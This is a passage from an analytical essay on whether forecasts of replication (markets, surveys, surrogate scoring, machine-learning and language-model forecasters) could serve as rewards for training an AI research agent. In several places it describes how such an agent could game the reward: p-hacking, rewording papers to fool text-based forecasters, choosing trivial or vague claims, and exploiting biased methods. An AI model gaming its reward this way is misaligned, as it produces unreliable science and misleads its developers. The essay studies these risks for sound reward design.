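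These figures rest on only 37 replications, about one for every 80 papers assessed. If 27 of 37 forecasts (73%) are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is roughly 57% to 85%. For repliCATS, which was right 68% of the time, it is about 51% to 80%. Thirty-seven replications are too few to tell which team is better, or whether people are excellent at forecasting replication or only slightly better than chance. The main reason to trust the figure of about 70% is that the earlier projects found similar accuracy.

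### Experts, beginners and classic findings

If forecasting replications takes expertise, a developer needs experts, or at least a model that imitates them. Marcoci and colleagues partly tested whether it does in a study of COVID-19 preprints. They took 100 claims from social and behavioural preprints posted in the first months of the pandemic, and other researchers completed 29 replications with enough statistical power to count. Two groups judged the claims using the IDEA procedure. The 98 "experienced" participants were mostly graduate students and working researchers who had judged claims for repliCATS before. The 88 "beginners" were undergraduates at an American university who earned extra course credit.

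After discussion, the experienced participants classified 61% of claims correctly and the beginners 69%, but the two groups' errors were almost the same size on average. Experience with replication research and scores on a statistics quiz didn't reliably predict who would do well. The beginners changed their minds more after discussion, usually in the right direction. Neither group had specialist knowledge of most topics, which ranged from COVID-19 humour in Italy to the severity of the disease among older Mexican adults, so the study compares general research skill rather than expertise in a subject.

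Neither result is impressive given the replication rate. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. A separate team's surveys were right for 72% of the same claims, and its market was right for 69%. The market's opening prices, which the organisers set from each claim's p-value, were right for 22 claims, and the closing prices were right for 20. Trading didn't improve accuracy in this case, though a difference of two claims is weak evidence.

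Accuracy also depended on the kind of replication. The experienced groups' final forecasts were right 72% of the time when a team collected new data, but only 54% of the time when it used an existing dataset. The instructions had asked about replications with new data, so part of the gap may be because people were forecasting a different test from the one used to check the claim. A developer who rewards research based on forecasts would need to tell the forecasters exactly how an audit would work.

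Laypeople can also do better than chance. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, showed 27 findings to 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, and those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time. Much of forecasters' skill seems to come from judging whether a result is plausible and whether the statistics are strong. This may make forecasting easier to automate, but it also means that an agent may be able to earn rewards by fooling fairly unsophisticated judges.

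In the most recent test, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds of markets on classic experiments in social psychology and decision making that students at the University of Hong Kong were replicating. Sixteen of the 28 findings (57%) replicated, while the forecast was 70% in the markets and 65% in the survey. Both methods were right about 18 findings (64%).

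The correlation between market price and outcome was 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.69. For the survey it was 0.26, and the interval included zero. The Brier scores were 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey. Forecasting the 57% base rate of replication every time would have scored about 0.245, so the survey added almost nothing to the base rate. Eight of the 28 predictions were harder than usual because success depended on several tests at once. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that such forecasts complement replications rather than replace them.

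| Findings | Replications | Market | Survey average | Structured groups | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pooled projects | 103 | 73% | 66% | – | 50% |
| SCORE | 37 | 73% | – | 68% | – |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 69% | 72% | 61% (experienced), 69% (beginners) | 66% |
| Classic experiments | 28 | 64% | 64% | – | 57% |

Forecasters have been less accurate on studies less like these. Marcoci and colleagues mention a set of 22 tests from another DARPA program, which checked whether established theories held in a new setting instead of repeating a study. Surveys and markets were each right only half the time. They also mention five cancer studies in mice, none of which replicated. Experts correctly predicted whether the replication would find a significant effect in only 30% of cases. Five studies is a very small sample. Still, a research agent will presumably report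 new findings more often than close variations on published ones, so both results are reasons to doubt that 70% accuracy would carry over to its work.

Premise 2 therefore holds for people to a modest degree. Their forecasts about published social science are good enough to rank claims, but they include many mistakes. Collecting forecasts also takes time and many people. Markets usually stay open for about two weeks, and the COVID-19 market drew an average of 16 traders per claim. Shorter markets might do nearly as well, since Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the total reduction in error came within the first hour. Even so, human forecasters couldn't keep up with a training run that needs thousands of rewards a day. They could instead judge a sample of an agent's findings, or supply forecasts for a faster model to learn from.

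### Paying forecasters before anything resolves

Human forecasters need an incentive too, but SCORE couldn't just wait for the outcomes, because most of its claims would never be tested and the rest would take a year or more. In its market, the Replication Markets team paid only on claims that someone tried to replicate, and made those payoffs larger to compensate for the untested claims. For its surveys, the team wanted to award prizes every month, so it had to score forecasts without knowing any outcomes.

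Peer prediction methods score people's forecasts by comparing them with one another, without needing to know the results. In a simple version, a forecaster earns money for agreeing with another forecaster chosen at random. Honest answers can be the best strategy if everyone else is honest, but the score measures agreement rather than accuracy. Someone who doubts a famous study but expects others to believe in it may earn more by pretending to believe in it too. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, note that participants in experiments have settled on dishonest strategies more often than on the honest one.

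Liu and Chen's alternative, the surrogate scoring rule, starts with a noisy stand-in for the outcome and corrects the score for the noise. Let y be the real outcome (1 if the claim would replicate, 0 if not) and z the stand-in. The stand-in has two error rates: e₀ is the chance that z = 1 when y = 0, and e₁ is the chance that z = 0 when y = 1. If S(p, y) is the ordinary score for a forecast p, such as the Brier score, the surrogate score is

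φ(p, 1) = [(1 − e₀)·S(p, 1) − e₁·S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 1, and

φ(p, 0) = [(1 − e₁)·S(p, 0) − e₀·S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) when z = 0.

Suppose e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.3, and a forecaster gives a claim a 0.8 probability of replicating. The ordinary Brier score would be 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't. The surrogate score is −0.26 when z = 1 and 0.74 when z = 0, but its expected value equals the ordinary Brier score. If the claim would replicate, z is 1 with probability 0.7, and the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. If it wouldn't, the expected score is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. Without the correction, the forecaster would do best by predicting the stand-in instead of the outcome, so someone who believed 0.8 would report 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

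The correction makes the scores noisier. In this example the two possible scores are 1.0 apart, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary Brier score. If both error rates were 0.45, the scores would be 6 apart, and telling a good forecaster from a lucky one would take very many claims. When the error rates add up to 1, the stand-in contains no information and the formula divides by zero.

The organiser still needs a stand-in and its error rates. Liu and Chen use another forecaster's answer as the stand-in. If that person gave a probability, a random draw turns it into a yes or no, so that 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. The error rates come from how often forecasters agree. If a share π of the claims would replicate, the chances that one, two or three randomly chosen forecasters all say yes to the same claim are

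π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀,

π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀², and

π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The organiser can count all three in the survey answers and solve for π, e₀ and e₁. With π = 0.6 and the error rates above, 46% of single answers are yes, and two forecasters both say yes for 30% of claims. If their answers were unrelated to the claims, both would say yes 21% of the time, so the organiser can infer how much they know from the excess agreement. If everybody agrees to say yes to everything, the solution has e₀ + e₁ = 1, and the rule pays them nothing.

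The equations can't distinguish a crowd of honest forecasters from one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think. To tell them apart, the organiser must either know whether more than half of the claims would replicate or assume that the forecasters do better than chance. The first is hard to know in social science, where SCORE's replication rates were close to half. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) describes a version that builds the stand-in from everybody's predictions and estimates its error rates across many questions.

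*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) explains how the team used the rule in SCORE. Each month's claims came in 30 batches. The team ranked participants by their surrogate scores on each batch and gave prizes to the best, long before any replication had finished. In the COVID-19 project, a batch had ten claims, and the top four forecasters won $80, $40, $20 and $20. Participation rose after the prizes began. However, the guarantee of honesty applies to the score, not to prizes for high rank. A forecaster competing for a prize may gain from exaggerating, and with only ten claims in a batch, luck probably decided many of the prizes.

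There is some evidence that surrogate scores identify good forecasters. Liu and Chen's scores ranked participants much as the true scores did on seven sets of human judgements with known answers. In the COVID-19 project, the average of the five top-ranked forecasters for each claim was right 76% of the time, against 72% for the whole survey, but this is a difference of only one claim out of 29. Liu and colleagues also found that survey forecasts weighted by surrogate score agreed closely with market prices. This is weaker evidence because the forecasts and prices could share the same mistakes.

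Shared mistakes are the main problem with surrogate scoring. The equations assume that, among claims with the same outcome, one forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to another's. If that were true, the correlation between two sets of forecasts would equal the product of their correlations with the outcome. For the COVID-19 preprints, the correlations with the outcome were 0.25 for the experienced groups and 0.41 for the market, so the correlation between their forecasts should have been about 0.1. It was 0.68. The correlations with the outcome are rough because they come from 29 claims, but sampling error can't plausibly explain so large a gap. Both sets of forecasters had read the same preprints and seen the same p-values, so they were often wrong together. Surrogate scoring rewards this agreement as if it were accuracy, so forecasters would score well on a finding that misled them all in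 the same way.

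## Forecasts by machines

Computer models, unlike people, can make forecasts fast enough for a training run. The models researchers have tried differ mainly in their inputs. Some use a few statistics from the original study, some use the wording of the paper, and some use both. Researchers can also have a large language model judge a claim directly, or have it simulate a study's participants and check whether the effect appears. Most of these models are trained on past replications, of which only several hundred exist.

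### Models of a study's statistics

In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on 131 replications from psychology and economics, of which 56 had succeeded. For each one they recorded the original study's sample size, effect size and p-value, and whether the claim was about one variable or about an interaction, where the effect of one variable depends on another. They also included background facts, such as how often other researchers had cited the paper. Their best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For example, a tree might split the studies by whether the sample was larger than some cutoff, then by whether the claim was an interaction, and make a prediction for each resulting group.

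Altmejd and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the data, trained the model on the rest and tested it on the hidden part. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting failure. It correctly predicted 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes. These rates imply about 46 predictions of success, of which 31 were right, so roughly a third of the claims it predicted would replicate did not.

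These figures could overstate the model's accuracy because the team had used them to choose the model. As a stricter test, the team preregistered predictions for the experiments from *Science* and *Nature* that human traders also forecast. The model was right about 71% of them, with an AUC of 0.73. This was a good result for such an inexpensive method, although the traders did better, with 18 out of 21 correct (86%).

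No forecaster can be right every time, because replication is partly luck. If an effect is real and the replication has a 90% chance of detecting it, a forecaster who knows the effect is real will still be wrong one time in ten. Altmejd and colleagues suggest that the highest realistic accuracy is 90% or a little less. If it is 90%, and guessing is right 50% of the time, an accuracy of 69% achieves (69 − 50)/(90 − 50) ≈ 0.48, or about half of the possible improvement over guessing.

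A model with only the effect size and p-value did worse than the full one, but a rule that uses only the p-value did about as well as prediction markets. Gordon and colleagues tried predicting success whenever the original p-value was below 0.005. *Predicting Replication Outcomes*, a blog post that reanalyses their 103 findings, counts 74 correct predictions for the rule and 75 for the markets. When the rule predicted success, it was right 35 times out of 49 (71%), compared with 47 out of 72 (65%) for the markets. The difference could be chance, but the two-week markets did no better than the rule on predictions of success, which matter most for rewards.

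The rule works because of statistical power, the chance that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real. A p-value below 0.05 corresponds to a z-score (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) above 1.96. A study whose expected z-score is exactly 1.96 reaches significance half the time, and so would a replication of the same size. Journals mostly publish the significant half, in which the median z-score is 1.96 + 0.67 = 2.63, or a p-value of 0.0084. A published p-value well below 0.0084 therefore suggests that the study had better than even odds of reaching significance again, while one of 0.04 suggests that it reached significance by luck.

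For the 49 findings outside social psychology, the rule was right only 61% of the time, while predicting success every time would have been right 65% of the time. In a regression on all 103 findings, the market's prediction and the rule each added predictive information that the other lacked, so the traders must have noticed things that the p-value doesn't show. A research agent could also satisfy the rule by trying analyses until one gave a p-value below 0.005.

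### Models of a paper's wording

Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used the text instead. They trained their model on 388 papers that other researchers had tried to replicate, and removed the p-values and sample sizes so that it had to rely on words. The model used the frequency of each word in a paper, along with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words found in similar contexts. Its AUC was 0.74. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”*, Uzzi says the model is about 75% accurate, similar to a prediction market but "at a small fraction of the cost".

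Wu and colleagues then scored 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. By the model's estimates, experiments replicate less often than other kinds of study, and papers that get more media attention are less likely to replicate. A paper's citations and the prestige of its authors' universities were unrelated to its estimated chance of replicating. Replicating this many papers would be infeasible, which makes the model useful but also means that most of its estimates can't be checked.

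Wording might predict replication only because it reflects the topic or the method. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues (2024), in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, tested this on 299 studies, 42% of which had replicated. A model that used sample size, effect size, p-value, keywords, details of the authors and many other facts had an average AUC of 0.696. Adding the text that described the study raised the AUC to 0.725. The gain is small, and the model with text did better in only 70% of 10,000 random splits of the data. The gain was larger, from 0.67 to 0.82, when they trained on papers from before 2012 and tested on 63 newer ones.

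The studies that replicated tended to have detailed, complex and confident descriptions. Descriptions of the others were vaguer but more positive, and more often told a story in which a dilemma arises and the authors resolve it. Herzenstein and colleagues suspect that authors have a hunch about whether their result is solid, and that those with doubts try harder to persuade. Experienced readers may pick up the same cues. The model's predictions for 99 of the studies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the prices human traders set, though it was not trained on those prices.

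Two groups wrote to the journal to object to Wu and colleagues' model. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt it and found 37 duplicates among the 388 training papers. Duplicates can inflate a model's test score, because the same paper can end up in both the training and test data. The first rebuild had an AUC of 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.76 after the pair removed the duplicates and three papers with contradictory labels and tuned the model, so the duplicates don't explain the model's success.

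Their second objection, which is harder to address, is that the model's scores correlated with features of style that have no bearing on whether an effect is real, such as the number of nouns (0.29) and the number of named people, places and organisations (−0.45). They tested 220 such features, and five correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Style also varies between journals, so an apparent difference in replicability between two subfields may partly be a difference in house style.

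The psychologist Molly Crockett led the other letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of its co-authors argue in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* that 388 papers are far too few to learn from, and that most of the 14,126 come from different journals and subfields. A model's accuracy can change a lot when its material changes even slightly. Wu and colleagues had proposed using their model for studies that are especially hard to repeat, such as those that follow people for years, but these are probably the least like the training papers. The critics also expect authors to learn which phrases score well once funding depends on the scores.

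Wu and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023), but the two co-authors thought the reply avoided the substance of their points. Wu and colleagues' best evidence is that they trained a model on one subfield and tested it on another. The critics respond that all the papers used came from prestigious journals and had seemed important enough for somebody to replicate.

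These objections matter more for rewarding research than for deciding which published papers to replicate first. A correlation between a paper's nouns and whether its findings replicate can help a laboratory make that decision for as long as the correlation lasts, but an agent rewarded on the same model's forecasts can change the nouns in its paper without changing its study.

### SCORE's machines

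SCORE's three machine teams had thousands of human judgements to learn from but a limited set of replication outcomes, so they built their systems to predict what human experts would say about a claim. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicate from claims that do not.

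These two results are compatible. If people give a fifth of all claims a forecast below 0.4, a machine that does the same for a different fifth still matches the spread of their forecasts.

Each system estimated human forecasts, which are themselves only estimates of the outcome, so errors build up at both steps. If people's forecasts correlate at 0.4 with the outcomes, and the machine's forecasts correlate at 0.5 with people's, the machine's forecasts will correlate at about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with the outcomes. The machine could only do better by learning something about replication that the people had missed, and training it to agree with them does not reward that.

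The Center for Open Science takes the result as a reason for caution about the earlier successes. Those models had learned directly from replication outcomes, which should have helped. But they were also tested mostly on psychology experiments, whereas SCORE's claims came from many fields, closer to the variety a general research agent would produce.

Pennsylvania State University, which led the artificial market in SCORE, also tried putting people into such a market. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe how it works:

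1. Software extracts 41 features from a paper, including its statistics, facts about its authors and where it appeared.
2. Each trading program represents one past replication and buys only the contract that matches how that replication turned out. A program based on a failed study only ever buys "will not replicate".
3. A program buys if the new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper and the price suits it.
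4. During training, programs that make a profit stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves, so unprofitable strategies die out.

The closing price depends on whether the new claim looks more like past successes or past failures. Chakravorti and colleagues trained the programs on 402 outcomes, 351 of them from psychology and economics. In April 2023 they ran 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. In the hybrid markets, researchers from the relevant field traded alongside the programs.

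When only programs traded, every closing price was between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. The prices had a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every claim. They ranked the claims slightly better than chance (an AUC of about 0.62), though 30 claims are too few to rule out luck. When people traded alongside the programs, prices ranged from 0.35 to 0.90, but the predictions were right for only 16 claims and the Brier score was 0.246. When people traded without the programs on 15 of the claims, the predictions were right for nine and the Brier score was 0.244.

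Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets matched or beat the artificial ones in most fields. They base this on the mean absolute error, the average gap between price and outcome, which was lower for the hybrid in four fields out of six. With five claims per field, that is weak evidence. The measure also favours exaggeration. If a claim has a 0.6 chance of replicating, a price of p has an expected error of

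0.6(1 − p) + 0.4p = 0.6 − 0.2p,

which is smallest when p = 1. By the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw, none of the three kinds of market clearly beat a coin.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a contest for automated methods of any kind, to see whether anyone else could do better. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) describes the first round. Teams received hundreds of outcomes from earlier replication projects to learn from, and 132 SCORE claims to forecast whose outcomes had not been published. For each claim they got details of the article, the text of the result, and the effect size and p-value where available. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time. The paper reported only that p was below 0.05, and the organisers supplied a more exact figure of 0.006. Each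 team could enter up to three sets of forecasts, and the Center compared teams by their best sets, which makes all the results look slightly better than they should.

None of the ten teams beat a constant forecast of 0.5. They all beat random numbers, but those are easy to beat, because random forecasts between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecast. A preprint on the first two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, gives a median AUC of 0.53 and a median accuracy of 51%. Claims had about a 50% chance of replicating, whatever confidence the teams expressed in them.

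The Center then released the outcomes for those 132 claims, and 15 teams used them to prepare for a second round with 130 new claims. This time every team's best entry scored below 0.25. The median AUC rose to 0.66 and the median accuracy to 63%. According to the preprint, the top entries matched or beat earlier forecasts for the same claims, depending on the comparison.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
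|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour project |
| Replication rate | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Median AUC | 0.53 | 0.66 | – |
| Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The released outcomes probably explain much of the improvement. They came from the same program as the new claims, so the teams could learn what separates successes from failures in SCORE's mix of fields, rather than in older projects that had mostly repeated psychology experiments. New entrants can't be the whole explanation, because eight teams took part in both rounds and all eight went from scoring worse than 0.25 to scoring better. But those teams also had months to improve their methods, and the contest doesn't show how much of their gain came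 from that rather than from the released outcomes.

Even in the second round, forecasts for claims that replicated overlapped heavily with forecasts for claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science reports that the first group centred on a little under 0.6 and the second on 0.5. With an AUC of 0.66, the typical model would give a claim that replicated a higher reward than one that didn't only about two times out of three. An agent could still learn from such a noisy signal, but only if the errors were mostly random.

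The claims in the third round came from a new source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior, and 41 of the 46 had a finished replication in time. Six of the 15 teams were new, and a few teams scored well above 0.25. The teams' best entries still separated claims that replicated from those that didn't nearly as well as before, so scores worsened mostly because the forecasts were less well calibrated, especially the highest ones.

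The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had anchored on the earlier replication rates, which were up to nine points higher. Anchoring can be only a small part of the explanation, because making every forecast too high by 0.1 raises the Brier score by about 0.1² = 0.01, and the worst entries were further off than that. Those entries must have contained forecasts that were confident and wrong, perhaps because the models had learned patterns that hold in SCORE but not in health research.

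Luck may explain some of the rest. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives every claim either 0.3 or 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Over 41 claims, that score would typically vary by about 0.03 in either direction, so about one time in twelve the forecaster would score no better than someone who gave every claim 0.5. With 130 claims, that would almost never happen. In August 2026 the Center promised a fuller analysis for the autumn, including a comparison with SCORE's own machines.

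Poor calibration would matter mainly if the developer needed a threshold, for instance to stop the agent from publishing findings with a forecast chance of replication below 0.5. The contest also suggests that a forecaster needs recent outcomes from the kind of research it is judging, so a developer would have to keep replicating some of the agent's findings to keep the forecaster useful.

### Simulating the participants

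A language model can also forecast replication by answering as a study's participants might. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, tried this with 14 studies from a large replication project, nine of which had replicated. One study asks people whether they would travel 20 minutes to save $20, and people are more willing when the item costs $30 than when it costs $250. Saynova and colleagues collected 1,000 answers per study from each of four models and ran the original statistical test on them. If the effect appeared, they counted this as a prediction that the study replicates.

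The highest reported F1 score, 77%, came from Mistral 7B, a small model that gave usable answers for 11 studies, seven of which had replicated. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted successes that were real) with recall (the share of real successes that the model predicted). Mistral 7B predicted six successes and was right about five. Predicting success for all 11 studies would have given an F1 of 78%. The model's precision of 5 out of 6 is better than the 7 out of 11 that replicated, but this is very weak evidence with so few studies. The models' training data may also have included the replication results, which had been public since 2018.

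Simulated people also vary too little. At settings that make a model's output less random, nearly every simulated participant gave the same answer. A standardised effect size is the difference between two groups divided by how much individuals vary, so it becomes very large when they barely vary. Saynova and colleagues got values as high as 21.6, while none in the human studies was above 2.

Simulation has worked much better for predicting the results of new experiments. For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. They had GPT-4 read each version of the material and answer as members of such a sample would, then used the differences in simulated answers between versions to predict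 469 effects. Many of the experiments came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised those results. In an earlier working paper on almost the same set, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may well do better.

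A correlation of 0.85 isn't directly comparable with the results of the replication contest, even though it seems far better, because the tasks differ. A model can get a high correlation by separating messages that move people a lot from those that hardly move them. A forecaster of replication starts with claims that have already passed a significance test and has to work out which of them passed only by luck. Large, obvious differences between experiments are less help with that task.

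Correlation also doesn't depend on scale. If a model predicts every effect to be twice its true size, the correlation is still perfect. Suppose this model predicts an effect of 0.2 standard deviations for a replication with 400 people in each of two groups. The standard error is √(2/400) ≈ 0.07, so the expected z-score is 2.83 and the chance of a significant result is about 81%. The true effect is half that size, 0.1, which gives an expected z-score of 1.41 and a chance of only 29%, so the model greatly overestimates the chance that the claim replicates.

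The two tasks are still related, because an accurate estimate of an effect's size, together with the planned sample size, gives a forecast of replication. That forecast also wouldn't depend on how the agent wrote up its results or which analysis it chose to report. But GPT-4 succeeded with surveys in which people read something and answer questions, which suits a model that works with text. It is less clear that simulated participants could help estimate, for example, the effect of unemployment on a country's crime rate.

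The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, which opens in December 2026 with a pilot prize pool of $500,000, will test predictions like these on a wider range of studies. It asks entrants to forecast the results of randomised trials from their pre-analysis plans, in which researchers set out their methods before they see any results. The organisers warn that models trained on published research inherit its bias towards positive findings. A forecaster with that bias would expect most interventions to work, so it would over-reward an agent for reporting that they do.

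## What replicability leaves out

A developer who rewards replicability has to choose a test of it, and the choice makes a large difference. Tyner and colleagues judged the SCORE replications by 13 tests. The success rate was 74.8% on the most lenient and 28.6% on the strictest, with a median of 49.3%. Some of the tests don't suit every kind of study, but that hardly explains the gap, because the two extreme rates come from almost the same number of papers (153 and 157).

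The usual test requires only a significant effect with the same pattern. The strictest requires the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that fit the new data reasonably well. The most lenient is a meta-analysis, which pools the two studies, gives more weight to the more precise one, and counts a success if the pooled effect is significant. Suppose a study estimates that a course raises test scores by 0.40 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.15. Four possible replications would fare as follows:

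| Replication's estimate | Standard error | Usual test | Original inside replication's interval | Pooled effect significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The replication that estimates 0.15 finds an effect, but a much smaller one, as many replications in SCORE did. The one that estimates 0.60 fails the interval test because its effect is too large. The last one is imprecise, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.49, so it is consistent with the original but not statistically significant.

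Pooling would be a bad basis for a reward because it counts the agent's own study as evidence. If that study has a z-score of 3 and a replication of the same size finds exactly no effect, the pooled z-score is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, which still passes. The interval test gives the agent a reason not to exaggerate its effects, but the test is easier to pass when replications are small and imprecise. The correlations between pairs of tests ranged from 0.20 to 0.98, with a median of 0.51, so an agent that learns to satisfy one test won't necessarily do well on another.

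### Replicability and other signs of credibility

Replicability is also a poor guide to whether a claim passes other kinds of check. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between SCORE's measures of replicability, reproducibility and robustness. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. The figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably wrong, because whether a claim got a robustness test depended partly on whether it had reproduced. Noise in the measures may also make them look less related than they are.

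Abatayo and colleagues also compared these three measures with other possible signs of credibility, and the typical correlation was only 0.08 in absolute value. No field did consistently well. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) but the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%). The difference in replication could easily be due to chance, but the difference in reproducibility is too large to be. The Center for Open Science links the difference in reproducibility to how much data researchers in each field share.

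The Center concludes that no single indicator captures a finding's credibility, and that broadly applicable shortcuts are unlikely to exist. Eight of SCORE's leaders argue for a wider range of assessments in *Reimagining and diversifying assessment of the credibility of research findings* (Nosek and colleagues, 2026). But requiring a finding to pass every check wouldn't work either. Nosek told Brown that policymakers could use almost no research if they treated good research practices as an all-or-nothing checklist. An agent rewarded on that basis would almost never earn a reward, so it would have little to learn from.

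*Credibility Beyond Replicability*, an article on research methods in psychology, treats replicability mainly as a matter of reducing false positives. Psychologists usually distinguish four kinds of validity. A study has statistical validity if its pattern is more than chance, internal validity if the supposed cause produced the effect, construct validity if its measures capture what they are meant to, and external validity if the result holds elsewhere. Repeating a study with the same design mostly tests statistical validity.

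### Findings that replicate too easily

Suppose an agent can study whether people who sleep less feel more tired, which has a 0.99 chance of replicating, or whether a cheap blood test predicts depression, which has a 0.30 chance. If the reward equals the chance of replicating, it is more than three times as large for the sleep study, so the agent learns to ask questions whose answers are already well known.

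Researchers can get a higher replication forecast by making their claims vaguer. *Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of estimating what share of ravens are black. A researcher who says the share is between 0 and 1 will always be right, but nobody learns anything from the estimate.

Nobody knows what the ideal replication rate is. Tyner and colleagues point out that exploratory research can benefit from unlikely ideas, which produce many false leads and an occasional large reward. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018) simulates scientists who compare rival models, and measures how often their favoured model is supported again in a replication. When this happened more often, the scientists tended to take slightly longer to find the true model. The correlation was only 0.26, and real science is far more complicated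 than the simulation, but the result suggests that a high replication rate and fast discovery needn't go together.

A flaw in a study's design can also make a false claim replicate. Research on the "hot hand", the idea that a basketball player who has just scored is more likely to score again, is an example. The original study found that players did about as well after a run of hits as after a run of misses, and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved that a common way of measuring the effect is biased. The original study and its replications were vulnerable to this bias, and correcting for it reverses the original conclusion.

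The student magazine De Econometrist (2026) illustrates the bias with coins. If you flip a fair coin four times, work out the share of heads among the flips that come straight after a head, and average that share over many such sequences, you get 40.5% rather than 50%. Pooling all the flips that follow a head would give 50%, but averaging by sequence gives HHHH, which has three such flips, the same weight as HTTT, which has only one. A player who scores 50% of the time both overall and after a hit is therefore doing better after a hit than a coin would on this measure.

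The hot-hand study claimed that an effect was absent, and SCORE didn't try to replicate claims of that kind. But the same bias can make an effect appear where there is none. An agent that recorded 1,000 sequences of four coin flips and compared the average share of heads after heads with 50% would wrongly conclude that coins tend to switch sides, with a z-score of about 7. Almost every replication with the same design would succeed. A forecaster who predicted this would be right about the replication, and the agent would earn close to the full reward for a false claim.

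More replications of the same kind wouldn't remove a consistent bias in the method they share. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* explains that combining estimates from one method removes some of the error but leaves this bias. *Perspectives on scientific error* warns that too much direct replication can produce precise but wrong answers. Both recommend triangulation, which means studying a question with several methods that have different weaknesses. A developer could reward only claims that survive a test with a different method, but the forecaster would then have to predict the result of that test, and researchers have mostly trained and tested forecasters on ordinary replications.

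### Findings that hold only in some places

A replicability reward can also undervalue a true finding. Suppose text-message reminders raise attendance only at clinics with long waiting times, and one clinic in five has long waiting times. If the agent claims that reminders work and a laboratory tests this at a random clinic, the claim will replicate about 20% of the time. The agent therefore earns little for finding a real effect that some clinics could use.

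If the agent specifies "at clinics with long waiting times", the chance that the finding replicates might rise to 90%. The reward then teaches the agent to state the limits of its findings, which is useful. But it also gives the agent a reason to add pointless limits, such as "at this clinic, on weekdays in March", and to abandon effects whose limits it hasn't worked out yet.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fair test of the claim. Tyner and colleagues ask how researchers today should replicate a 2009 American study that used President Obama as its example of a leader. The new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. *What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about the original claim. By this definition, a failure at a clinic with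 short waiting times counts against the broad claim about reminders, but a study there isn't a replication of the narrower claim. The developer should therefore have the agent state where its claim applies before anybody forecasts or tests it.

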